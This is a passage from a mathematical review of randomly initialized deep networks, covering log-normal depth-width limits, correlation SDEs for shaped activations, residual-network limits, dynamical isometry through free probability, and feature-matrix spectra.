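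The correction made little difference to training. The same study trained 100 tanh networks of width 64 with 96 hidden layers on MNIST for each of three settings. Average test accuracy was 71.3% with $C_W=1$ and no biases, 89.3% on the infinite-width edge and 90.3% on the corrected edge. The last two accuracies differ by less than the statistical error, so most of the gain came from choosing a good point on the edge and a suitable scale for the first layer.

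## Depth that grows in proportion to width

The expansions in $1/n$ hold the depth fixed, and their corrections grow with $L/n$. To describe deep networks, one can let depth and width go to infinity together, with $L/n$ tending to a fixed number $T$. Each layer then changes the size of the signal by a random relative amount of order $1/\sqrt n$. The variances of these changes add up over the layers to order $L/n$, which stays finite and nonzero. Taking the width to infinity first gives $T=0$ at any depth, so the randomness disappears, while taking the depth to infinity first at fixed width gives $T=\infty$.

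### One input and the log-normal limit

For a homogeneous activation without biases, the variance of the output given the hidden layers is $q\,A_1\cdots A_L$, a product of independent factors with mean one. Its logarithm is a sum of independent terms, so the central limit theorem applies. Write $A=1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ has variance $\gamma/n$. The constant $\gamma$ is 2 for a linear network and 5 for ReLU. Since $\ln(1+\epsilon)\approx\epsilon-\epsilon^2/2$, each term has mean about $-\gamma/(2n)$ and variance about $\gamma/n$, and in the joint limit

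$$\ln(A_1\cdots A_L)\;\to\;\mathcal N\big(-\tfrac12\gamma T,\;\gamma T\big).$$

The output is a Gaussian variable whose variance is log-normal. Hanin and Nica proved this in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) for any independent weights with a symmetric distribution, no point masses and finite moments. The shape of the weight distribution affects the result only through its fourth moment in the first layer, which contributes a term of order $1/n$. If the layers have different widths, the sum of $1/n_\ell$ replaces $L/n$, so one layer of width 50 counts as much as two of width 100. Their error bound for the distribution function of the logarithm is of order $(\sum_\ell 1/n_\ell^2)^{1/5}$, or $n^{-1/5}$ when depth equals width.

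The log-normal approximation is already useful at moderate size. For a ReLU network with width 100 and 32 hidden layers, the exact fourth cumulant at unit variance is 11.3, and the approximation gives $3(e^{1.6}-1)=11.9$. The approximation is less accurate for higher moments. The exact ratio of the network's sixth moment to that of a Gaussian is 99, and the approximation gives 122.

In a ReLU network as deep as it is wide, $\gamma T=5$, so the median of the conditional variance is $e^{-2.5}\approx0.08$ of its mean, and about 1.3% of networks account for half of the output variance. As $T$ grows, the output of nearly every network shrinks towards zero, while the output variance over all networks stays at $q$. At fixed width, the limit of the logarithm is $-\infty$ because each term has a negative mean. Hanin and Nica print it as $+\infty$.

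Their main concern was the gradient problem in training. In a ReLU network, the squared length of the derivative of the last layer's activations along a fixed input direction follows the same product law. This remains true with biases, although the output then loses its product form. The sign-reversal symmetry used earlier for the tangent kernel also holds with biases, so each unit is still active with probability one half, independently of the size of its derivative. Gradients therefore vary between networks as much as a log-normal variable with $\gamma T=5L/n$, even when $C_W=2$ keeps their mean square constant.

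### Growth rates at fixed width

At fixed width, the law of large numbers gives a growth rate for the logarithm of the signal's length. For a linear network with $C_W=1$, the rate per layer is half the mean of $\ln(\chi^2_n/n)$:

$$\lambda=\tfrac12\Big[\psi\big(\tfrac n2\big)+\ln\tfrac2n\Big]\approx-\frac1{2n},$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of $\ln\Gamma$. The rate is $-0.289$ at width 2 and $-0.005$ at width 100. Physicists call such a rate a Lyapunov exponent. Fluctuations around it grow as $\sqrt L$, so the logarithm of the length is again approximately Gaussian at large depth.

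Kogler, Schwarz and Kittle (2026), in *Optimal Initialization in Depth*, extended this to leaky ReLU, with slope $\alpha\neq0$ for negative inputs. The rate follows from the identity $\ln x=\int_0^\infty(e^{-t}-e^{-xt})\,dt/t$, which replaces the logarithm of a sum over units by a product of independent averages. Each average is elementary, and the result is

$$\lambda=\frac12\ln\frac{C_W}n+\int_0^\infty\frac1{2t}\left[e^{-t}-\frac1{2^n}\Big(\frac1{\sqrt{1+2t}}+\frac1{\sqrt{1+2\alpha^2t}}\Big)^n\right]dt.$$

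With $C_W=2/(1+\alpha^2)$, which preserves the mean square, the rate is $-\gamma/(4n)$ to first order, where $\gamma=(5-2\alpha^2+5\alpha^4)/(1+\alpha^2)^2$. The constant $\gamma$ also sets the log-normal variance. The table gives exact rates at this weight scale.

| Width | Linear | Leaky ReLU, $\alpha=0.1$ | Leaky ReLU, $\alpha=0.01$ | Typical change in length over 100 layers, $\alpha=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
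| 2 | −0.289 | −0.822 | −1.435 | $2\times10^{-36}$ |
| 8 | −0.065 | −0.188 | −0.214 | $7\times10^{-9}$ |
| 32 | −0.016 | −0.040 | −0.041 | 0.02 |
| 128 | −0.004 | −0.010 | −0.010 | 0.37 |

Orthogonal weight matrices preserve lengths, so using them removes exactly the linear network's rate. At width 8 with $\alpha=0.1$, this leaves $-0.123$.

The rates in narrow networks depend strongly on $\alpha$ because, with probability $2^{-n}$, all units of a layer are negative and the layer multiplies the signal by $\alpha$. For ordinary ReLU, $\alpha = 0$, so the integral diverges to $-\infty$ and a network of width $n$ outputs exactly zero after about $2^n$ layers on average.

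Kogler and colleagues prove the law of large numbers and the central limit theorem for a wide class of weight distributions. For Gaussian weights the proofs are elementary, because homogeneity makes the changes in the logarithm from layer to layer independent and identically distributed. With other weights, the change at each layer depends on the direction of the signal, so the theorems are harder to prove. In their simulations with tanh, the logarithm did not look Gaussian.

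They also propose choosing the weight scale that makes the rate zero. At width 8 with $\alpha=0.1$, the weights are then about 21% larger than usual. The mean square grows by about 46% per layer, because no single scale can preserve both the typical size and the mean square. To reduce the remaining spread, they draw several networks and keep the one whose output size is closest to one. They tested the method on networks of width 2 with 60 layers, trained to learn a polynomial of degree 5. With the usual scale, the median loss among the best 80 of 100 runs was 3.18, about the loss of a network that always outputs zero. The corrected scale reduced it to 0.63, and selecting among several draws reduced it to 0.22. These networks are extremely narrow, and at width 128 the correction to the weights is only 1%.

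### The angle between two inputs

For two inputs to a ReLU network without biases, the lengths factor out as they do for one. What remains is the angle $\theta_\ell$ between the two activation vectors of layer $\ell$. Given $\theta_\ell$, the next layer draws $n$ independent pairs $(u_j,v_j)$ of standard Gaussians with correlation $\cos\theta_\ell$. With $a_j=\phi(u_j)$ and $b_j=\phi(v_j)$,

$$\sin^2\theta_{\ell+1}=\frac{\sum_{i<j}(a_ib_j-a_jb_i)^2}{\sum_ia_i^2\,\sum_jb_j^2}.$$

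The angle is therefore a Markov chain, since its next value depends only on the current one. Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, study $\ln\sin^2\theta_\ell$, because the noise multiplies the angle and so adds to the logarithm. They expand the logarithms of the numerator and the denominator to second order around their means. This requires averages of products of up to four activations, which at two inputs are the mixed moments

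$$J_{a,b}(\theta)=\mathbb E\big[\phi(u)^a\phi(v)^b\big].$$

Cho and Saul's formulas cover $a=b$, but their integration method does not extend to $a\neq b$. Jakub and Nica instead integrate by parts. For $a\ge2$ and $b\ge1$, this gives

$$J_{a,b}=(a-1)\,J_{a-2,b}+b\cos\theta\;J_{a-1,b-1}.$$

The starting values are elementary. For example, $J_{3,1}=2J_{1,1}+\cos\theta\,J_{2,0}$, which equals

$$J_{3,1}=\frac1{2\pi}\Big[(2+\cos^2\theta)\sin\theta+3(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\Big].$$

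They also solved the general recursion as a finite sum whose coefficients involve the Bessel numbers $\frac{a!}{b!\,k!\,2^k}$ with $k=(a-b)/2$, which count the ways to pair up all but $b$ of $a$ objects. They found this connection by looking up the first few coefficients in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. The moments are elementary here because they involve only two inputs, so the orthant probabilities that obstruct the fourth cumulant at four inputs never appear.

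For small angles and large width, the mean and variance simplify to

$$\mathbb E\big[\ln\sin^2\theta_{\ell+1}\big]\approx\ln\sin^2\theta_\ell-\frac{2\theta_\ell}{3\pi}-\frac2n,\qquad \mathrm{Var}\big[\ln\sin^2\theta_{\ell+1}\big]\approx\frac8n.$$

The term $2\theta/(3\pi)$ is the collapse present at infinite width, which comes from units that are active for only one of the inputs. The $1/n$ terms remain even when the inputs are so close together that the same units are active for both. In that case, if $K$ units are active, the squared angle is multiplied by a ratio of two independent chi-squared variables, $\chi^2_{K-1}/\chi^2_K$. The logarithm of this ratio has mean about $-1/K$ and variance about $4/K$, where $K$ is close to $n/2$.

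If one ignores the noise, the reciprocal of the angle grows by $\frac1{3\pi}+\frac1{n\theta}$ per layer, and inputs at an angle of order one end up at

$$\theta_L\approx\frac{3\pi}{n\,(e^{L/n}-1)}.$$

For $L$ much smaller than $n$, the angle is the infinite-width value $3\pi/L$. When depth equals width, the angle is 42% smaller than that value, and at greater depths it falls exponentially rather than as $1/L$.

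Jakub and Nica compared their theory with 5,000 simulated networks of width 256, starting from an angle of 0.1. To predict the distribution of angles, they treated $\ln\sin^2\theta$ at each layer as Gaussian given the previous angle and iterated numerically through the layers. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distribution functions, found no significant difference between the predicted and simulated distributions after one layer ($p=0.987$) or after 30 ($p=0.186$). The infinite-width rule gives every network the same angle, but the variance formula implies that after 30 layers a one-standard-deviation difference changes the angle by a factor of about 1.6.

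They also trained 45 architectures for one epoch on three image data sets. Networks with smaller predicted angles at the last layer tended to be less accurate. The architectures also differed in depth and width, which affect training in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the angle.

The noise can be included in the joint limit. Li and Nica (2023), in *Differential Equation Scaling Limits of Shaped and Unshaped Neural Networks*, magnify the correlation near one by following $q_\ell=\ell^2(1-\rho_\ell)$, which tends to $9\pi^2/2$ at infinite width. In the joint limit, it satisfies a stochastic differential equation (SDE), an equation of motion driven by a Brownian motion $B_t$, with $t=\ell/n$ as time. One term of their printed equation for $q$ has the wrong sign: $-2q\,dt$ should be $+2q\,dt$. The equation for $\ln q$ that they simulate is correct. In terms of the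 reciprocal angle $y=1/(n\theta)$, the equation becomes linear,

$$dy=\Big(\frac1{3\pi}+2y\Big)dt-\sqrt2\,y\,dB_t,$$

and a linear equation has an explicit solution. For any two inputs in different directions, the distribution of the final angle is given by

$$n\,\theta_L\;\to\;\frac{3\pi}{\int_0^Te^{\,s+\sqrt2B_s}\,ds}.$$

### Activations that approach the identity

The rescaled equation describes how fast two inputs merge, but their correlation still tends to one. A ReLU layer changes the correlation by an amount that does not shrink with $n$, so after a number of layers proportional to $n$ the correlation is already close to one. For inputs to stay distinct in the limit, each layer must change the correlation by only about $1/n$.

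Li, Nica and Roy (2022), in *The Neural Covariance SDE*, achieve this by making the activation more linear as the network grows, a technique known as shaping. Their shaped ReLU has slope $1+c_+/\sqrt n$ for positive inputs and $1+c_-/\sqrt n$ for negative ones. It is the identity, up to a factor, plus a multiple of $|x|$ of size $(c_+-c_-)/(2\sqrt n)$. The closed form for the absolute value then gives the correlation map $\kappa(\rho)\approx\rho+\nu(\rho)/n$, with

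$$\nu(\rho)=\frac{(c_+-c_-)^2}{2\pi}\Big(\sqrt{1-\rho^2}-\rho\arccos\rho\Big).$$

Let $V_t$ be the covariance matrix of $m$ inputs at layer $tn$. In the joint limit, its entries satisfy

$$dV^{ab}=\nu(\rho^{ab})\sqrt{V^{aa}V^{bb}}\;dt+dM^{ab},$$

where the noise terms $dM^{ab}$ and $dM^{cd}$ have covariance $(V^{ac}V^{bd}+V^{ad}V^{bc})\,dt$. This is the rule for products of Gaussians that gave the fourth cumulant of a linear network. The activation appears only in the drift. Given $V_T$, the outputs are Gaussian with covariance $V_T$.

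When depth is proportional to width, if the slopes approach 1 more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$, all correlations jump to one, and if they approach it faster, the limit is that of a linear network. In the slower case, Li and Nica recover a non-trivial limit by reducing the depth. With slopes $1+c_\pm/n^p$ for $p<\tfrac12$ and a depth proportional to $n^{2p}$, the noise vanishes and each correlation follows the ordinary differential equation $d\rho/dt=\nu(\rho)$.

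Several of these equations have explicit solutions. For one input to a shaped ReLU network, the drift is zero and $V_T$ is log-normal with the linear network's constant $\gamma=2$. Without drift, $V$ is the covariance of a linear network, and *Geometric Dyson Brownian Motions and the Free Log-Normal Limit* (2026) writes its equation as $dV=V^{1/2}\,dS\,V^{1/2}$, where $S$ is a symmetric matrix of Brownian motions. The determinant of $V$ is then a product of independent factors, and its logarithm is Gaussian with mean $\ln\det V_0-m(m+1)T/2$ and variance $2mT$. For a single output the joint law is explicit, because the random matrix can be replaced by $V_0$ times a single random number, as at finite width, and in this limit that number is log-normal.

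For a smooth activation with $\phi(0)=0$ and $\phi'(0)=1$, shaping means using $s\,\phi(x/s)$ with $s=a\sqrt n$. The variance at one input then satisfies

$$dV=b\,V(V-1)\,dt+\sqrt2\,V\,dB_t,\qquad b=\frac{1}{a^2}\Big(\tfrac34\phi''(0)^2+\phi'''(0)\Big).$$

The reciprocal $1/V$ obeys a linear equation, which gives

$$V_T=\frac{E_T}{1/V_0-b\int_0^TE_s\,ds},\qquad E_s=e^{\sqrt2B_s-(1+b)s}.$$

If $b\le0$, as for tanh, the denominator stays positive. If $b>0$, it can reach zero, where the variance explodes, becoming infinite at a finite ratio of depth to width. Li and colleagues identified this threshold with a general test for explosions. The solution also gives the probability that an explosion ever happens, which equals the probability that a Gamma variable with shape parameter $1+b$ is smaller than $bV_0$.

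Li and colleagues apply the criterion to softplus, $\ln(1+e^x)$, recentred at a point $x_0$, and report that it is stable for $x_0\ge\ln\frac54\approx0.22$. Substituting the derivatives they list gives a threshold of $\ln\frac74\approx0.56$ instead. An earlier numerical search by other researchers chose $x_0\approx0.41$. Li and colleagues count this value as stable, but it is slightly unstable, and with $a=1$ and $V_0=1$ about 3% of networks that use it would eventually explode.

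### Residual networks of infinite depth

A residual network adds each layer's output to its input. Hayou (2022), in *On the infinite-depth limit of finite-width neural networks*, takes

$$Y_\ell=Y_{\ell-1}+\frac1{\sqrt L}\,W_\ell\,\phi(Y_{\ell-1}),$$

with independent Gaussian weights of variance $1/n$. The factor $1/\sqrt L$ makes every layer a small random step, so the limit of infinite depth exists at fixed width. It is the solution of

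$$dX_t=\frac1{\sqrt n}\,\|\phi(X_t)\|\,dB_t,\qquad 0\le t\le1,$$

where $B_t$ is now an $n$-dimensional Brownian motion. *Neural signature kernels as infinite-width-depth-limits of controlled ResNets* (2023) finds a similar driftless equation for residual networks that read a path, with noise that depends on the path.

At width 1, the distribution of $X_t$ is known for two activations. With ReLU, the state stays at $X_0$ if $X_0\le0$, and otherwise it is log-normal, $X_t=X_0e^{B_t-t/2}$. Hayou constructed the other activation to make the equation solvable. Let $h(u)=\frac2{\sqrt\pi}\int_0^ue^{s^2}ds$ and $\phi(y)=e^{h^{-1}(y)^2}$. Then $X_t=h(u_t)$, where $u_t$ follows an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a Brownian motion pulled back towards zero. Given $u_0$, $u_t$ is Gaussian with mean $u_0e^{-\pi t/4}$ and variance $\frac12(1-e^{-\pi t/2})$. The infinite-depth limit therefore depends on the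 whole activation function, unlike the infinite-width limit, where the output is always Gaussian.

For a linear residual network of any width, the length of $X_t$ is exactly log-normal given its starting value. The logarithm grows by a Gaussian amount with mean $(\frac12-\frac1n)t$ and variance $t/n$. With ReLU, the noise is the same but the drift is $(K_t/2-1)/n$, where $K_t$ is the number of positive units at time $t$. That number changes randomly, so the law is only approximately log-normal. If each unit is positive half of the time and not all of them start negative, the average drift is

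$$\frac1{4(1-2^{-n})}-\frac1n,$$

which is negative up to width 3 and positive from width 4. In simulations with 100 layers, Hayou found that a log-normal distribution fitted well even at width 2.

In these networks, the order of the width and depth limits does not matter. Each layer adds a variance of order $1/(Ln)$ to the logarithm of the length, so $L$ layers add a variance of order $1/n$ at any depth. Letting the width grow afterwards removes this randomness, and the state becomes Gaussian with a variance that grows as $e^{t/2}$. Hayou's theorem for the opposite order, as printed, has $e^t$, but the accompanying text and the infinite-width recursion both give $e^{t/2}$. *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks* (Hayou and Yang, 2023) proves that the covariance at several inputs has the same limit in any order. In this limit, the correlations follow $d\rho/dt=\nu(\rho)$ with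 $(c_+-c_-)^2=1$, which is also the equation for shaped networks of moderate depth. Li and Nica equate the covariances as well, but the variances also grow in the residual network. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026) extends the exchange of limits to trained linear networks.

### Why most cases need simulation

The solvable equations either are linear or become linear after a change of variable. For two inputs to a shaped ReLU network, the angle satisfies

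$$d\theta=-\frac{(c_+-c_-)^2}{2\pi}\,(1-\theta\cot\theta)\,dt+\sin\theta\,dB_t,$$

and nobody has found such a change of variable. With $m$ inputs there are $m(m+1)/2$ coupled equations, or 5,050 for 100 inputs. Solving each pair separately would not suffice, because the noise in $V^{12}$ and $V^{34}$ is correlated through the other four covariances among these inputs. Hayou's residual networks at fixed width are harder still. The correlation between two inputs does not satisfy an equation of its own, since its noise depends on the full state vectors.

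Simulating the equation for shaped networks takes little compute. The time step must be small compared with $T=L/n$, but it does not depend on the width. With a step of 0.01, a network with 10,000 layers of width 10,000 takes 100 steps. Li and colleagues compared this method with 8,192 shaped ReLU networks of depth and width 150. The simulations closely matched the distribution of the networks' final correlation, for which the infinite-width equation gives only a single value. Prediction from data remains difficult because it requires the law of $V_T$ conditional on observed outputs, and Li and colleagues know of no straightforward way to compute it or sample from it.

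## Singular values and feature spectra from random matrix theory

The quantities so far describe a network's output at one input or a few. This section covers two matrices whose size grows with the network. The Jacobian contains the derivatives of the last hidden layer's activations with respect to the input. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is taken over a data set with as many inputs as a layer has units.

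If every layer and the input have width $n$, the chain rule gives

$$J=D_LW_L\cdots D_1W_1,$$

where $D_\ell$ is the diagonal matrix of the slopes $\phi'(z_j^{(\ell)})$. Hanin and Nica's log-normal law describes how $J$ changes the length of one fixed direction. The singular values of $J$ cover all directions, and the largest is the greatest factor by which $J$ stretches any small change in the input. At infinite width and fixed depth, the mean squared singular value is $\chi^L$, which is 1 on the edge of chaos. But a mean of 1 allows many values near zero and a few very large ones.

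### A transform that multiplies

The eigenvalues of a product of two matrices normally depend on the eigenvectors of the factors as well as their eigenvalues. Free probability deals with a case where the factors' eigenvalues alone determine those of the product. Two large random matrices are free if the eigenvectors of one point in directions unrelated to those of the other. Independent matrices become free as they grow if rotating one of them leaves its distribution unchanged, as it does for Gaussian and uniformly random orthogonal matrices.

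For a matrix with non-negative eigenvalues, let $m_k$ be the mean of their $k$-th powers, and define

$$M(z)=\sum_{k\ge1}\frac{m_k}{z^k},\qquad S(M)=\frac{1+M}{M\,z(M)},$$

where $z(M)$ is the inverse function of $M(z)$. The function $S$ is the S-transform, and for free matrices the S-transform of the product is the product of the S-transforms. This gives the spectrum of a deep linear network in three steps.

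1. If $W$ has independent Gaussian entries of variance $1/n$, the moments of $WW^T$ are the Catalan numbers 1, 2, 5, 14, and so on. Their generating function gives $z=(1+M)^2/M$, so $S=1/(1+M)$.
2. For a product of $L$ such matrices, $S=(1+M)^{-L}$, and therefore $z=(1+M)^{L+1}/M$.
3. As $z$ comes down from infinity, $M$ grows smoothly until $z$ reaches the largest eigenvalue, where $dz/dM=0$. This happens at $M=1/L$.

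The largest squared singular value of the product is therefore

$$\frac{(L+1)^{L+1}}{L^L},$$

which is 4 for one matrix, 28.5 for ten, and about $e(L+\tfrac12)$ for many. A direction chosen in advance keeps its length in this limit, but with ten matrices some other direction becomes 5.3 times as long.

The whole density is elementary too, with $L$ as an ordinary variable. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, write the singular value $\sigma$ and its density in terms of an angle $\theta$ between 0 and $\pi/(L+1)$:

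$$\sigma^2=\frac{\sin^{L+1}((L+1)\theta)}{\sin\theta\,\sin^L(L\theta)},\qquad \rho(\sigma)=\frac2\pi\sqrt{\frac{\sin^3\theta\,\sin^{L-2}(L\theta)}{\sin^{L-1}((L+1)\theta)}}.$$

Random matrix theorists know this as the Fuss–Catalan law, which *Product of Ginibre matrices* (2011) places in a larger family of distributions.

### Activations and orthogonal weights

A nonlinear activation contributes the S-transform of $D_\ell^2$, which depends only on the distribution of the squared slope. The simplest case is an activation whose slope is always 0 or 1. If the slope is 1 with probability $p$, the edge of chaos requires $C_W=1/p$, and

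$$z=\frac{1+M}M\Big(1+\frac Mp\Big)^L\ \text{(Gaussian weights)},\qquad z=\frac{1+M}M\left(\frac{p+M}{p\,(1+M)}\right)^L\ \text{(orthogonal weights)}.$$

For ReLU, $p=\tfrac12$ whatever the size of the signal. For hard tanh, which is the identity between $-1$ and 1 and constant outside, $p$ approaches 1 as the preactivation variance $q$ falls. The table gives the largest squared singular value on the edge of chaos, and its last row has $q\approx0.15$.

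| Activation and weights | 10 layers | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, Gaussian | 28.5 | 273 |
| Linear, orthogonal | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU, Gaussian | 54.4 | 544 |
| ReLU, orthogonal | 25.8 | 270 |
| Hard tanh with $p=0.99$, orthogonal | 1.11 | 2.73 |

The spread of the whole spectrum follows a simpler rule, because relative variances add when free matrices are multiplied. On the edge of chaos, the variance of the squared singular values of $J$ is

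$$L\,(v_D+v_W),\qquad v_D=\frac{\mathbb E[\phi'^4]}{\mathbb E[\phi'^2]^2}-1,$$

where $v_W$ is 1 for Gaussian weights and 0 for orthogonal ones. For ReLU, $v_D=1$.

A network has dynamical isometry if all its singular values are close to 1. Pennington and colleagues concluded that at large depth, no network with Gaussian weights can have it, and neither can ReLU networks with orthogonal weights. Orthogonal weights with a sigmoid-shaped activation can achieve it if the signal is small enough to stay mostly in the activation's linear part. For tanh, $v_D\approx8q^2$ at small $q$, so $q$ must shrink as $1/\sqrt L$ to keep the variance fixed. For hard tanh, $1-p$ must be of order $1/L$, so $q$ only needs to decrease logarithmically with $L$.

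If $q$ shrinks in this way, the spectrum has a limit at infinite depth that depends on few details of the activation. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2018), in *The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks*, found two such limits. With the variance held at $\tfrac14$, smooth activations such as erf give singular values between 0.57 and 1.56. Hard tanh and a ReLU with its kink moved away from zero give a limit where three quarters of the singular values equal 1.13 and the rest lie below 0.82. The values equal to 1.13 belong to directions that pass through the linear part of every layer. Pennington et al. also showed that a stable limit requires orthogonal weights, since any spread in the singular values of $W$ accumulates with depth.

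The 2017 study tested whether isometry speeds up training, using CIFAR-10 and networks on the edge of chaos with 200 layers of width 400 and no skip connections. By the formula above, a tanh network with $C_W=1.05$ has a variance of about 1 with orthogonal weights and about 201 with Gaussian weights. For ReLU, the variance is 200 with orthogonal weights and 400 with Gaussian weights. The orthogonal tanh network learned several orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU networks with each of four optimisers. At $q=0.025$, the time orthogonal tanh networks needed to reach a fixed accuracy grew only as $\sqrt L$. Training speed and test accuracy both peaked at a small non-zero $q$, which preserved isometry for longer during training than the most isometric initialisation did.

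At the end of the edge, where $C_b=0$, the signal shrinks by itself, but this does not produce isometry when the weights are Gaussian. Combette and colleagues show that the mean squared singular value falls there as a power of depth, while the standard deviation falls more slowly. For tanh, the rates are about $1/L$ and $1/\sqrt L$. Sine networks have a similar problem. The initialisation in *A new initialisation to Control Gradients in Sinusoidal Neural network* (2025) kept the largest singular value near 1 at every depth tested, but the other singular values still spread out. *JPmHC Dynamical Isometry via Orthogonal Hyper-Connections* (2026) applies dynamical isometry to networks with several parallel residual streams and proves some of its free-probability statements in the proof language Lean.

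### Why free probability applies

The slopes in $D_\ell$ depend on $W_\ell$ and on all earlier weights, so the matrices in the product are not independent. Pastur (2020), in *On Random Matrices Arising in Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that the known theorems did not cover this case and supplied a proof for Gaussian weights and bounded activations with bounded slope. The proof replaces each $D_\ell$ by an independent copy with the same slope distribution and shows that this does not change the limiting spectrum. *Tensor Programs III* (2020) also made the calculation rigorous, and *Asymptotic Freeness of Layerwise Jacobians Caused by Invariance of Multilayer Perceptron* (2021) proved freeness for orthogonal weights.

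Pastur's theorem does not cover ReLU, because ReLU is unbounded. For Gaussian weights, however, the sign-reversal symmetry used earlier for the tangent kernel makes the replacement exact at every width. The reversal also flips the unit's row in $W_\ell$, but that sign can be moved into the next weight matrix without changing its distribution. The singular values of $J$ therefore have the same distribution as if every unit were active with probability one half, independently of the weights.

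Dadoun, Hayou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks*, treat this independence as an approximation and extend the ReLU result to other weights. At fixed depth, the largest singular value is asymptotically the same for Gaussian weights whose covariances are much smaller than $n^{-5/2}$, and for independent non-Gaussian weights of variance $2/n$, provided that no single weight is too large. The non-Gaussian case includes networks with randomly removed weights if the remaining ones are scaled up to restore the variance. In summarizing the earlier theory, they state that the largest singular value grows as $L(C_W/2)^L$, but this is the growth of its square.

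All these results take the width to infinity at fixed depth. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026) instead studies how individual singular values move apart in products of matrices with on–off gates, without an infinite-width limit.

### The spectrum of the features

The second problem concerns the $P\times P$ covariance $\Sigma$ that a hidden layer passes to the next one, where $P$ is the number of inputs. If $P$ is fixed and the width $n$ grows, $\Sigma$ tends to the infinite-width kernel matrix. In practice $P$ is often comparable to $n$. If $P$, $n$ and the input dimension $n_0$ grow in proportion, each entry of $\Sigma$ still converges, but the small errors in the $P^2$ entries together change the eigenvalues by an amount that doesn't vanish.

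Pennington and Worah, in *Nonlinear random matrix theory for deep learning* (2017), solved this problem for one hidden layer, Gaussian weights and inputs with independent Gaussian components. Let the preactivations have variance one and let $\phi$ have zero Gaussian mean. The limit then depends on the activation only through two numbers,

$$\eta=\mathbb E[\phi(Z)^2],\qquad \zeta=\mathbb E[\phi'(Z)]^2.$$

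In terms of Hermite coefficients, $\eta$ is the sum of all the $a_k^2$ and $\zeta$ is $a_1^2$. Let $H$ be the $n\times P$ matrix of activations and $m_k$ the mean $k$-th power of the eigenvalues of $HH^T/P$. The series $y(t)=1+\sum_k(n_0/n)^{k-1}m_kt^k$ solves

$$y=1+(\eta-\zeta)\,tAB+\frac{\zeta\,tAB}{1-\zeta\,tAB},\qquad A=1+\frac{n_0}P(y-1),\quad B=1+\frac{n_0}n(y-1).$$

This is a quartic equation for $y$. Expanding it in $t$ gives the moments one at a time, starting with $m_1=\eta$ and $m_2=\eta^2(1+n/P)+\zeta^2n/n_0$.

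If $\zeta=0$, as for the absolute value with its mean subtracted, the solution is the Marchenko–Pastur law, the spectrum that $HH^T/P$ would have if all entries of $H$ were independent. Pennington and Worah conjectured that this remains true after any number of layers. In their simulations with $\zeta=0$, the spectrum at layer 10 approached the one-layer prediction as the width grew. It did not when $\zeta$ was 0.498, 0.733 or more.

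*Eigenvalue distribution of some nonlinear models of random matrices* (Benigni and Péché, 2019) proved the conjecture for any fixed number of layers and bounded analytic activations. It also showed that the one-layer equation holds for non-Gaussian weights and inputs whose distributions have light enough tails.

### A linear map plus noise

The quartic equation has a simple interpretation. According to *A traffic approach for profiled Pennington-Worah matrices* (2024), the activations have the same limiting spectrum as a linear network's activations plus an independent matrix of noise. For unit-variance preactivations,

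$$\phi(WX)\;\longrightarrow\;\sqrt\zeta\;WX+\sqrt{\eta-\zeta}\;N,$$

where $X$ is the matrix of inputs and $N$ has independent entries of variance one.

The correlation map explains why. Scale $\phi$ so that $\eta=1$ and set $C_b=0$, $C_W=1$. Given $\Sigma$ at one layer, the mean of the next matrix has entries $\kappa(\Sigma_{ab})=a_1^2\Sigma_{ab}+a_2^2\Sigma_{ab}^2+\cdots$. Independent high-dimensional inputs are nearly orthogonal, with correlations of order $1/\sqrt n$, so the quadratic terms are of order $1/n$. Their common average affects only a single eigenvalue, and their fluctuations are too small to affect the others. On the diagonal, all the terms add up to one. The mean is therefore effectively

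$$a_1^2\,\Sigma+(1-a_1^2)\,I.$$

The next layer has $n$ units, so its actual matrix is an average of $n$ random terms with this mean. In the limit, this averaging multiplies the S-transform by $1/(1+rM)$, where $r=P/n$. Fan and Wang (2020), in *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that repeating these two operations gives the limiting spectrum at every layer. Because relative variances add, the variance $v_\ell$ of the eigenvalues follows

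$$v_\ell=a_1^4\,v_{\ell-1}+r.$$

The variance grows by $r$ at each layer in a linear network, but converges to $r/(1-a_1^4)$ for any nonlinear activation. This limit is $2.2r$ for ReLU with its mean subtracted and $7.4r$ for tanh.

The input covariance matrix has weight $a_1^{2L}$ at layer $L$. After ten layers, this weight is 0.49 for tanh and 0.045 for centred ReLU. *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning* (2025) gives linear equivalents for deep kernel matrices and refers to a "curse of depth" in untrained networks.

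Fan and Wang also analyze the neural tangent kernel, whose spectrum is that of a weighted sum of the feature matrices of all layers plus a multiple of the identity. Their predictions agreed with simulated networks on synthetic data and CIFAR-10 images. Training changed the spectra and produced isolated large eigenvalues whose eigenvectors were highly predictive of the labels.

### The exact error of a linear readout

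In random-feature regression, the hidden layers stay at their random values and only the output weights are trained, here by least squares with ridge parameter $\lambda$. Let $\Sigma=H^TH/n$ be the covariance matrix of the last hidden layer on the training inputs, and let the targets $\mathbf t$ be a random linear function of the same hidden features plus noise of variance $s^2$. The test error follows from the spectrum of $\Sigma$.

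1. If one removes training input $a$ and refits, the error on it is exactly $[(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf t]_a$ divided by $[(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}]_{aa}$.
2. In a large system, the denominators all approach their average, $g(\lambda)=\frac1P\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}$.
3. Given the features, the targets have covariance $\Sigma+s^2I$. Averaging the squared errors over the training inputs gives the test error,

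$$\varepsilon=\frac{g(\lambda)+(\lambda-s^2)\,g'(\lambda)}{g(\lambda)^2}.$$

With the best choice, $\lambda=s^2$, this is simply $1/g(\lambda)$. The Marchenko–Pastur equation then gives $g$ at each layer from $g$ at the layer before:

$$g_\ell(\lambda)=\frac{g_{\ell-1}(\lambda')}{c\,a_1^2},\qquad \lambda'=\frac{\lambda/c+1-a_1^2}{a_1^2},\qquad c=1-r+r\lambda\,g_\ell(\lambda).$$

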